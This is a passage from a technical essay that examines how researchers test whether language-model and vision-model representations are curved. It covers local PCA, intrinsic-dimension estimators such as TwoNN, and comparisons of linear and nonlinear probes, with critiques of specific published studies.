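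The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, and in that many dimensions a point's nearest neighbours are unlikely to be close to it. If 1,800 points evenly filled a 20-dimensional ball, the 20 nearest neighbours of its centre would reach 80 per cent of the way to the edge. Such neighbourhoods are wide enough to reveal large-scale bending. On a 20-dimensional piece of a sphere, a residual of 10⁻⁵ would mean a neighbourhood radius of only 7 per cent of the radius of curvature. The whole data set would then be almost flat, and 20 global components should explain nearly all of its variance. Mabrok does not compare the local components with global ones.

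Such a small residual could also have trivial causes. With 20 neighbours, 20 components would leave no residual, whatever the shape. Mabrok's description of the measurement doesn't give the number of neighbours or components. A few coordinates with a very large range could also dominate the variance. Running the same code on random points with the same covariance would show how much of the result comes from these effects.

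Mabrok also estimated the second fundamental form from how tangent spaces rotate between neighbouring points, and reported that its size stayed bounded across layers. This does not show that the underlying manifold is smooth, because any finite set of measurements has a largest value.

### Large tangent angles in an Earth-observation model

Tangent angles gave the opposite result in a study of AlphaEarth, a Google model that turns satellite observations of a place into a vector of 64 numbers. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026) used 12.1 million vectors from the continental United States. They ran local PCA at 10,000 locations with 100 neighbours each and compared the tangent spaces of adjacent locations. The angle between them was above 60 degrees in 84 per cent of cases, and they concluded that the manifold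 is heavily curved.

The paper gives no chance level for these angles, and large angles are normal in 64 dimensions. Two random lines almost always meet at more than 60 degrees, and two random ten-dimensional subspaces have principal angles from about 45 to nearly 90 degrees. If the reported figure is the largest principal angle, or the angle between first components, unrelated tangent spaces would exceed 60 degrees nearly every time. The 84 per cent would then mean that adjacent tangent spaces are slightly more alike than chance, but the remaining difference could come from the manifold bending or from a poor estimate based on only 100 neighbours. Splitting each location's neighbours into two random halves and measuring the angle between the two fits would show how large the estimation error is.

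Rahman and colleagues compared the first local component with the first global one. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.169. They report a chance level of 0.125, but their formula, √(2/(64π)), gives 0.10, so the alignment is somewhat further above chance than they report. The average absolute cosine rose from 0.150 with 20 neighbours to 0.210 with 2,000.

Low alignment does not require curvature either. Suppose the vectors filled a flat subspace and each neighbourhood had equal variance in every direction within that subspace. The first local component would then point in an arbitrary direction within the subspace. The average alignment would be 0.22 if the subspace had 13 dimensions, the study's estimate of the effective number of global dimensions, and 0.17 if it had 22.

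The differences between regions follow a geographic pattern, which is some evidence that they reflect real structure. Alignment was highest in the Great Plains and parts of the Southeast, and tangent spaces changed most in the mountainous West, where the landscape changes quickly. Rahman and colleagues suggest that different physical processes may dominate in different places, so the main direction of variation changes even if the manifold is not strongly curved. This explanation is consistent with either a flat or a curved space.

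### Many flat regions fitted at once

PCA around one point at a time describes only a sample of places. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead covered the whole activation space with flat regions, using a mixture of factor analysers. This model assumes that each activation x comes from one of K regions, and that within region k

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ span its flat subspace, z is a random position within that subspace, and ε is noise, independent in each coordinate. Training adjusts the centres, the subspaces, the noise and the relative weights of the regions to maximise the probability of the observed activations.

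Shafran and colleagues trained twelve of these mixtures, each on 100 million activations, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The mixtures had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with ten dimensions. Some regions covered a single token in varied contexts, and others covered a broad theme such as films. The researchers asked a language model whether neighbouring regions shared a theme. Of 670 regions, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 per cent did so with all three. The researchers take this as a sign that nonlinear concepts extend across several flat regions.

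A bent surface would produce that pattern, but so would a large flat cloud cut into pieces. The researchers chose the number of regions in advance, so the regions' width partly reflects that choice. Cutting a circle into K equal arcs leaves about 0.66/K² of the variance off the tangents, which is 4 per cent for four arcs and 1 per cent for eight. Surfaces with more dimensions need many more pieces to get the same reduction. On an evenly filled ten-dimensional surface, going from 1,000 regions to 32,000 would make each region only about 30 per cent narrower, which would halve the share of variance that bending leaves off the tangents.

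That prediction suggests testing for curvature with the mixtures already trained, by measuring how the unexplained share changes with the number of regions and how the subspaces of neighbouring regions tilt. The study's main results concern how interpretable the regions are and how well they work for steering, but they also show that both the centres and the within-region directions carry information. On a benchmark about countries, continents and languages, using only the centres worked about as well in Gemma as using the full mixture. On multiple-choice questions, removing the within-region directions cut accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent.

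### Token embeddings may not form a smooth manifold

All these estimates assume that a tangent space exists. No flat subspace fits well at a corner, a sharp point or a place where surfaces of different dimensions meet, however small the window. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, looked for such places among token embeddings, the vectors a model first assigns to its input tokens.

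One test of the manifold hypothesis counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a smooth manifold, when r is small, the count is proportional to r raised to the manifold's dimension, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line. A statistically significant change in slope rejects the hypothesis at that token. A second test uses a weaker hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall at larger distances but not to rise.

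| Model | Tokens | Rejections of a manifold | Rejections of the weaker hypothesis, small / large radius | Smallest p-value for a manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

About one token in a thousand led to a rejection. The significance threshold was also one in a thousand, so without a correction for multiple testing, chance would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other two models. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values account for multiple testing. If the rejection counts do not account for it, many of the rejections could be false alarms. Even then, p-values as small as those in the last column would rarely arise by chance in 50,000 tests, so each model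 probably has at least one irregular token.

A rejection can also result from strong curvature rather than a break in the manifold. For points spread evenly around the weekday circle, the slope is 1 at very small distances but rises to 1.10 at r = 1 and 1.34 at r = 1.5, even though the circle is smooth. The test is therefore valid only at distances below the manifold's reach, which for a circle is its radius. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens, and acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a highly curved manifold could still fit.

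The estimated dimension varies greatly between tokens and between distances. In GPT-2, the median estimate was 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones. This variation is evidence against a single connected manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere, though estimates from sparse data can vary even when the true dimension does not.

Local PCA gives little sign of a low-dimensional surface in GPT-2 medium's token embeddings. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) ran it on the 1,200 nearest neighbours of individual tokens. The examples they list needed between 508 and 635 components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, while a cloud of random Gaussian points needed 611. Numbers such as "56" needed fewer components, and word fragments such as "oit" needed more. The researchers conclude that token embeddings lie on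 a lower-dimensional manifold, but at this neighbourhood size most tokens' neighbourhoods appear only slightly lower-dimensional than random points.

Irregular token embeddings do not rule out smooth curves for particular concepts in later layers. Two estimates of intrinsic dimension disagree at the embedding layer but roughly agree from the first layer onwards, and Mabrok argues from this that processing in the transformer creates a manifold that the embeddings lack. However, Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a typical transformer carries irregularities in its embeddings through to its output. By their dimension estimates at small radii, Mistral and Pythia meet those conditions.

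## Comparing intrinsic dimension with the number of principal components

A flat manifold has the same intrinsic and linear dimension, while a bent one has a larger linear dimension, as the weekday circle does with 1 and 2. Researchers can therefore look for bending without fitting paths or tangent spaces:

1. Count the linear dimensions by running PCA on all the activations.
2. Estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its nearest neighbours.
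3. Subtract the second number from the first, or divide the first by the second. A difference above 0 or a ratio above 1 suggests bending.

Intrinsic dimension and the number of principal components both depend on choices unrelated to curvature, and those choices can create or hide a gap between the two numbers.

### Counting linear dimensions

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along the principal components. For noiseless data, the linear dimension is the number of variances above zero. Real activations vary at least slightly in every direction, so researchers usually count the components needed to explain 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the variance. Another option is the participation ratio,

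PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²,

which equals m when m components have the same variance and the rest have none. The weekday circle varies equally along two axes, so its participation ratio is 2. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) computes both the 99 per cent count and the participation ratio.

Intrinsic dimension and the number of principal components can differ greatly. One example is a flat Gaussian cloud with 1,000 perpendicular directions and variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1000.

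| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 34 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 473 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 688 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 928 |
| Exact linear dimension | 1,000 |

The intrinsic dimension of this cloud is also 1,000, but the nearest-neighbour estimator derived below would return about 70 for a sample of 10,000 points. Comparing 70 with the 99 per cent count would give a large gap even though the cloud has no curvature, and comparing it with the participation ratio would give a negative gap.

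The threshold also determines whether a bend adds a linear dimension. A quarter of the weekday circle has 4.1 per cent of its variance off the main axis, so it has one linear dimension at a threshold of 95 per cent and two at 99 per cent.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the most common estimator of intrinsic dimension. TwoNN uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It assumes that the points lie on a d-dimensional manifold that is nearly flat and evenly populated out to r₂.

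Only one other point is closer than r₂, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the probability that this point lies within r₂/x of the centre is x⁻ᵈ. That is also the probability that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x:

P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ, for x ≥ 1.

The density of the points has cancelled out. Substituting x = eᵗ gives P(log μ > t) = e⁻ᵈᵗ, so log μ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. Averaging log μ over N points and inverting the result gives

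d ≈ N / Σ log μᵢ.

Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line to the sorted ratios instead, and left out the largest tenth because outliers can dominate the fit. In a 20-dimensional data set with many outliers, omitting that tenth changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.

As an example of the formula, take six activations at irregular positions on the weekday circle.

| Position (degrees) | r₁ | r₂ | log(r₂/r₁) |
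|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| 190 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.14 |

The logarithms add up to 3.37, and 6/3.37 = 1.78, although the true dimension is 1. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021), Denti, Doimo and colleagues replace N with N − 1 to remove the bias in small samples, which lowers the estimate to 1.49. Their 95 per cent confidence interval here runs from 0.65 to 3.5, so six points are too few to distinguish a curve from a surface. With 1,000 activations at random positions around the ring, the interval would be about 0.06 either side of the estimate. TwoNN would then give 1, while PCA would give 2.

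### Using more neighbours

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had proposed a maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004 that uses k neighbours. As Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, write it, the estimate at a point x whose neighbours are at distances T₁, …, T_k is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k/Tᵢ) ]⁻¹,

with the sum running from i = 1 to k − 1. For k = 2, this is 1/log μ. More neighbours reduce the random error, but the manifold then has to be nearly flat and evenly populated over a larger region.

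A third estimator, Gride, uses the ratio between a point's distances to two more distant neighbours, typically the k-th and the k/2-th nearest. Changing k shows how the estimate depends on scale. With TwoNN, a researcher can vary the scale by discarding points at random, which increases the distances between nearest neighbours. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2022) found that Gride gave more stable results because it keeps all the data. With either method, the usual advice is to look for a range of scales over which the estimate barely changes.

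### Seven weekdays are too few

TwoNN fails on the seven weekday centroids. Each day's two nearest neighbours are the same distance away, 0.868, so the ratio of the two distances is always 1, its logarithm is 0 and the estimate is infinite. Centroids from a real model would be less regular, but if the second neighbour were always 3 per cent further away than the first, the estimate would still be 34. The derivation assumes randomly scattered points, so it does not suit a concept with a few evenly spaced values.

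Using single activations doesn't necessarily solve the problem. With 100 prompts for each day of the week, the two nearest neighbours of a Tuesday activation will probably be among the other 99 Tuesday activations, so TwoNN will measure the scatter among activations for the same day.

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) studied this effect in eight language models. They collected 10,000 activations at nouns in Wikipedia text and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. With m activations per noun, Gride starts to include other nouns when k = m, and compares only different nouns once k reaches 2m. When plotted against k/m, the estimates for six values of k fell on nearly the same curve, which rose between k/m = 1 and k/m = 2.

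The effect can reverse a comparison between word classes. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appeared to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions when the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 activations per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

For the weekdays with 100 prompts each, k would have to be at least 200 to compare only different days, and at that scale the data are just seven clusters. The ring yields an intrinsic dimension of 1 only if activations also fill the arcs between the days, as they might if the prompts mention times such as Tuesday evening. Checking which day each activation's neighbours belong to would show what the estimator is measuring. Osman and colleagues did this for nouns and found that nearly all the neighbours shared the same noun in early and middle layers, but that the share fell to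 20–40 per cent in the final layers for the most varied samples.

### False gaps and hidden ones

Clusters can produce a gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of principal components without any curvature. If the activations for each of seven days form a flat three-dimensional cloud, and the clouds point in unrelated directions, TwoNN gives an intrinsic dimension of 3, but PCA can give up to 27 components, 21 from the clouds and 6 from the positions of their centres.

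Noise tends to hide a gap because even a small amount changes the distances between close neighbours, while barely changing the total variance. Suppose 1,000 activations lie around the weekday ring with a scatter of σ = 0.05 spread over 100 dimensions. The scatter is only 0.25 per cent of the variance, so two components still explain 99 per cent. But neighbours on the ring are typically 0.003 apart, which is far less than the scatter, so TwoNN mostly measures the noise and gives an estimate well above 2. Denti and colleagues had a similar result with 5,000 noisy points on a spiral in three dimensions. The true dimension was 1 but the estimate was 2.99, which left no gap even though the spiral was curved.

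More data can worsen the effect of noise on estimates of intrinsic dimension, because it brings neighbours closer together. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to 50,000 points on a flat plane. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension of 2, but larger samples gave higher estimates.

Other concepts in the same activations add to both counts. A month circle in a separate plane adds one intrinsic dimension and two linear ones, so a gap of 1 could come from the months even if the weekdays lay on a straight line. Adding ten flat dimensions to the weekday circle would leave the gap at 1 but reduce the ratio from 2 to 12/11, or about 1.09.

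When the true dimension is high, the estimators underestimate it, because even the nearest neighbours are far away and the density changes within r₂. Schulte and Rügamer show that this error grows sharply with the dimension. For 10,000 points from a Gaussian cloud with equal variance in 100 directions, I calculate that TwoNN would return only about 50. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also finds underestimates on artificial data, and proposes a measure of dimension derived by applying TwoNN to flat Gaussian clouds with unequal variances.

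Strong bending can instead inflate the intrinsic estimate. Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, examined networks that turn a longitude and latitude into a vector of 256 or 512 numbers. A smooth function of two coordinates can produce at most a two-dimensional surface. For a network called SatCLIP, three distance-based estimators gave 2.0 to 2.4 on 100,000 locations, but for another, GeoCLIP, they gave 11 to 13. Rao and colleagues interpret higher values as a sign of richer information. A likely geometric explanation is that GeoCLIP's surface folds too finely for the sample to resolve, so neighbouring points no longer lie on a nearly flat patch.

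The estimated dimension also depended on the estimator. One based on the angles between vectors gave 8.1 for the same version of SatCLIP and 7.7 for GeoCLIP, so the large difference between the networks disappeared.

### Testing the gap against measured curvature

Ansuini and colleagues (2019) found a large gap between linear and intrinsic dimension in the last layers of image classifiers, and conjectured that these layers' representations were highly curved. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, tested the connection by measuring curvature directly. For each image, they made 1,024 near-copies by removing different combinations of fine detail, passed them through the network, and fitted a quadratic surface to the resulting activations.

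In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, average curvature rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output, with a long plateau in between. The gap between the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension and the number of principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance did not follow this pattern. It was large in the first two layers, although curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second. Towards the last three layers, the gap and curvature had a weak inverse relationship.

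This is good evidence that the gap cannot substitute for their curvature measure, but the measure has its own problems. Like any curvature, it changes if a layer rescales its activations, whereas the gap does not. It is also an average over all directions perpendicular to the surface. A unit circle bends in only one of these directions, so its average curvature is 0.002 (1/511) in a 512-dimensional layer and 0.11 (1/9) in a ten-dimensional output layer. Some of the jump at the output could therefore come from the smaller number of dimensions. The near-copies are also a limitation, because they show how the network responds to a loss of fine detail, which may differ from how its representations vary between natural images.

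Researchers also use "curvature" for quantities closer to dimension. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model* (2026) defines local curvature as the share of a neighbourhood's variance outside its first principal component. A flat patch with equal variance in ten directions would score 0.9, so this measure depends heavily on intrinsic dimension.

### Attention heads in vision models

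*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) compares the TwoNN estimate with the number of principal components needed for 99 per cent of the variance. It does this for the output of every attention head in five large vision transformers, using 80,000 ImageNet photographs. The models were trained in different ways and include CLIP and DINOv2. The gap between the two measures widened with depth. The TwoNN estimate rose in the first half of each network and fell towards the end, while the number of components kept growing. Maiorca concludes that the outputs of the early heads are close to linear and that those of the later heads lie on more curved manifolds.

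Clustering could produce the same trend. The photographs came from 1,000 classes, about 80 per class. If later heads group them by class, a photograph's two nearest neighbours will usually belong to its own class, so TwoNN will measure variation within classes while PCA also includes the differences between them. Doimo found that such groups appear by the middle of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The first component's share of the variance also fell, from about 50 per cent in early layers to 10 per cent in late ones. As variance spreads over more directions, the number of components needed to explain 99 per cent of it can rise without any bending. Repeating the comparison within single classes would help separate these explanations.

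Andriopoulos and colleagues provide a more convincing case. In two robot-control tasks, they found bent one-dimensional curves that lay close to flat subspaces of two and three dimensions. With so few dimensions and up to 20,000 training examples, TwoNN is unlikely to make the large errors it makes in high-dimensional clouds. The intrinsic dimension also kept falling after the activations had collapsed into the flat subspace, which PCA with a fixed number of components could not detect.

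### Local dimensions in language models

In *Less is More* (2025), Ruppik and colleagues measured how intrinsic dimension varies within a language model. They sampled 60,000 token activations from the last layer of RoBERTa and ran TwoNN separately on the 128 nearest neighbours of each. The estimates varied widely between tokens. The random error in each estimate is only about 9 per cent, so a single figure for the whole model would hide real differences.

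Fine-tuning the model on a set of dialogues lowered the average local dimension for held-out dialogues from the same set by 1.19 standard deviations. For Wikipedia and Reddit text, the average changed by 0.1 standard deviations or less. In small transformers trained on modular addition, the average fell only in runs where the model eventually learned to solve problems outside its training data, and it fell when the model began to solve them.

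These experiments show that training changes local geometry, but they do not compare intrinsic dimension with linear dimension. A drop in intrinsic dimension could come from activations collapsing onto either a curved or a straight line.

Changes from layer to layer are also hard to interpret. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot increase when a layer transforms its input smoothly enough, as most network layers do. Yet estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B rise in the early layers, so the researchers conclude that the estimators do not track the true dimension. This argument is less decisive for a single token in a transformer. The theorem limits the joint dimension of all the tokens' activations, but each layer brings in information from other tokens, so the dimension at the last token can still increase.

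### What a gap can establish

On a smooth, connected manifold, a gap between the intrinsic dimension and the number of principal components proves that the manifold bends. The size of the gap is the number of extra dimensions the manifold occupies, but it does not measure how sharply the manifold bends or where. A helix, for example, is a one-dimensional curve that occupies three dimensions, so its gap is 2 whether it is tightly coiled or nearly straight. A ring warped out of its plane also has a gap of 2.

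Inferring curvature from this comparison in real activations requires an intrinsic dimension estimate that is stable across scales and evidence that the points do not form separate clusters. A useful check is to run the same estimator on a flat Gaussian cloud with the same covariance and number of points. Comparing the two estimates avoids having to choose a variance threshold and accounts for the estimator's tendency to underestimate high dimensions, although clusters could still lower the estimate for the real data.

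If a concept has one known degree of freedom, it may be unnecessary to estimate its intrinsic dimension. If its centroids vary smoothly with the concept's value and clearly need more than one dimension after allowing for noise, the curve through them must bend. For example, a character-count curve that spans about six dimensions must bend. This argument can also work for the seven weekday centroids, even though TwoNN cannot be applied to them.

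## Comparing linear with nonlinear probes

Probes look for bending indirectly, by trying to read a concept's value from the activations. A linear probe predicts the value from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, while a nonlinear probe can also use products, thresholds or angles. If the nonlinear probe does better, the activations contain information about the value that a weighted sum misses, and many researchers take this as a sign of a nonlinear representation. The procedure is:

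1. Choose the target, meaning the number, set of numbers or category that the probes have to predict for each concept value.
2. Split the activations into training, validation and test sets, with paraphrases of the same prompt in the same set.
3. Train a linear probe and a nonlinear one on the same training set, and choose the settings of both on the validation set. State the nonlinear probe's type, size and regularisation.
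4. Score both probes on the same test set and subtract the linear score from the nonlinear one. The result is the probe gap.
5. Estimate the gap's uncertainty by resampling the test prompts and retraining with different random seeds.
6. Repeat everything with labels that have no real connection to the concept.

The usual nonlinear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or two hidden layers.

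### Small gaps and unsuitable baselines

Most published gaps between linear and nonlinear probes are small enough that their uncertainty matters. *PoolBench* (2026) flags a concept as nonlinear if an MLP beats a linear probe by more than 0.03 in AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. The researchers fixed this threshold in advance, but it is 60 per cent of the smallest difference their benchmark was designed to detect, so a gap could exceed it through noise alone.

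*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, found an average gap of 0.037 between linear and MLP probes for whether an answer was true. The two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style, and the researchers concluded that the MLP extracted nothing meaningful beyond the linear signal. The overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion, because both probes are tested on the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes, so the difference between them can be reliable even when their separate intervals overlap. Resampling the questions and recomputing the difference each time would give the right interval for the difference.

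The linear baseline also has to be a trained probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares a trained MLP with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate activation. The paper interprets a large gap between the two as nonlinear encoding, but a concept stored along a straight line would produce the same gap if the output matrix did not read that direction.

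### Probes that learn the task themselves

If a representation preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) made this point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and proposed a measure of the problem called selectivity. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising the tag for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

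| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP's 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe on real tags is not evidence of nonlinear encoding, because the same MLP can memorise most of a random mapping from words to tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular form of regularisation for probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

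Some researchers subtract selectivities instead of accuracies. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) did this for 25 language models, using probes for a word's base form and its grammatical inflection. The MLP was less selective than the linear probe on average, and they concluded that its extra capacity captured spurious correlations. But a gap in selectivity can reflect differences between the probes more than the representation. In the table above, the linear probe is 21.5 points more selective than the large MLP, and all of that difference comes from the random tags.

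A negative gap in selectivity does not rule out nonlinear encoding. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. After they tuned the settings for selectivity, the best MLP was less selective than the linear-style probe but still more accurate, at 92.8 against 91.0 per cent. They concluded that some syntactic information was not available to the simpler probe.

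Control tasks assume that the representation can't encode the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74 per cent on random tags, although other tests suggested that the probe itself learned little. A random tag depends only on the word, so any representation that identifies the word also contains its tag.

The control should test for whatever shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes at the layers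 they focused on did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. For the month questions described earlier, in which the starting month is correlated with the answer, the equivalent would be to shuffle the answers among prompts with the same starting month.

A nonlinear probe also needs a nonlinear baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used an MLP to read spatial relations from CLIP, a model of images and text. The MLP scored 0.214 on the paper's scale when reading an early layer and 0.218 when given only the list of words in the input. A linear probe scored 0.359 on the same word list, so a more flexible probe can do worse than a linear one.

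The probe might also read the inputs to a calculation and do the calculation itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes to read the hundreds digit of a sum from Gemma 2 2B before the model had written its answer. At layer 5, MLP probes could read the digits of both input numbers with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. But the probes could read the sum accurately only in much later layers, so they were probably not doing the addition themselves. The 560 training examples were also probably too few for them to learn addition.

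### One ring, three verdicts

The choice of target can create or remove a gap between linear and nonlinear probes without any change in the activations. On the weekday circle, three reasonable probes each give a different result.

| Probe | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Day number, 0 to 6 | R² = 0.66 |
| Projection onto a plane, then reading the angle | Day number, 0 to 6 | R² = 1 |
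| Linear classifier | One of seven days | 100% correct |

R² is the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts. With θ as the day's angle on the circle, the best linear prediction of the day number is

3 − cos θ − 2.08 sin θ.

It gives 2 for Monday, whose number is 0, and 4 for Sunday, whose number is 6. For n equally spaced values on a circle,

R² = 6 / ((n² − 1) sin²(π/n)),

which is 0.66 for weekdays, 0.63 for months and 0.61 for a very large number of values.

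The linear classifier succeeds because it has a separate weight vector for each day. If each vector points from the centre to its own day, the correct day scores 1 and no other day scores more than 0.62. The probe gap on this circle is therefore 0.34 for regression and zero for classification. It is also zero for a linear regression that predicts the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the day number.

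Sun and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. Linear regression on the digit's value failed at every layer. A linear classifier, an MLP and a circular probe all reached about 92 per cent accuracy in the last four or five layers. The circular probe projects the activation onto a plane and reads the angle. The researchers rounded linear regression's output to the nearest digit, which made it look worse. On an ideal ring of ten digits, linear regression has an R² of 0.63 but gets at most two digits right after rounding.

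The circular probe can succeed even if the activations don't form a ring. If the average activations for ten digits span nine dimensions, some linear projection will place them evenly around a circle in any order. Retraining the probe with the digits in a shuffled order would show how much of its accuracy depends on the real order. For Gemma, the better evidence is that the digits formed a circular layout in the first principal components, which the researchers computed without the labels.

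Shuffling the labels is less informative for a classifier than for a regression. On the weekday circle, a linear classifier separates the seven days perfectly under any permutation of their labels. A linear regression that predicts the day number does depend on the order, with an R² of 0.66 for the calendar order and an average of 0.33 over all permutations.

A stricter test is to hold out whole concept values. A linear map fitted to predict the sines and cosines of six weekdays will place the seventh correctly if the days lie on a ring, but usually not if their positions are arbitrary. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested number embeddings this way in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. Each model they studied has a single embedding for every integer from 0 to 999, so every number in the test set was new to the probe. Their sinusoidal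 probe represents each candidate number as a fixed list of sines and cosines and picks the number whose list best matches the embedding. It identified the exact number almost perfectly in most models, far more often than linear regression did, and scored zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings.

Kadlčík and colleagues present this as evidence against a linear encoding of numbers. But the sinusoidal probe, like regression, applies only a linear map to the embedding, and differs only in how it codes the target. The probe also works only if it assumes the right shape for the encoding. It did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, although that model gets fewer than 0.4 per cent of additions and subtractions wrong.

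### A perfect linear probe on a curved path

A linear probe can also succeed on a strongly curved representation. Suppose the model adds a third coordinate of 0.1k to the weekday circle, where k is the day number, so that the days lie on one turn of a helix. The third coordinate has only 4 per cent of the variance, but a linear probe that uses it alone predicts the day number with an R² of 1. The curvature is still 0.99, and the path from Monday to Thursday is still 1.37 times as long as the straight line between them.

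Linear and nonlinear probes can perform equally well on a representation with almost any amount of curvature, provided the value rises evenly along some direction. In one language model, a linear probe predicts the number of characters in a line with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts lie on a curve. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) found no clear advantage for an MLP with 256 hidden units over a linear probe, and concluded that models represent number values linearly or nearly so. But the MLP would also have no advantage if the values lay on a helix, because a linear probe could already predict them from position along the axis.

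### Black and white, mine and yours

The best-known gap between linear and nonlinear probes comes from the Othello model mentioned earlier, which predicts legal moves. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), MLP probes could recover the board state from the model's activations but linear probes could not, which suggested a nonlinear representation. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the gap came from the colour labels. When pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, linear probes did better than the earlier MLPs. The table shows accuracy in per cent at four points in the network.

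| Probe and labels | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| MLP, black or white | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would score 61.8.

A linear probe fails on the colour labels because a piece's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let m be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black when mt is 1 and white when mt is −1. If all four combinations of m and t are equally common, mt is uncorrelated with both m and t, so no weighted sum of them predicts the colour. An MLP probe can compute the product. The four combinations could lie at the corners of a flat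 square, so a gap of more than 20 points between the two probes does not require curvature.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the linear representation. They changed the owner of a piece by adding a vector to the activations, then counted errors in the legal moves that the model predicted for the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors after this edit, compared with 0.12 after the earlier study's more complicated edits based on MLP probes and 2.72 with no edit.

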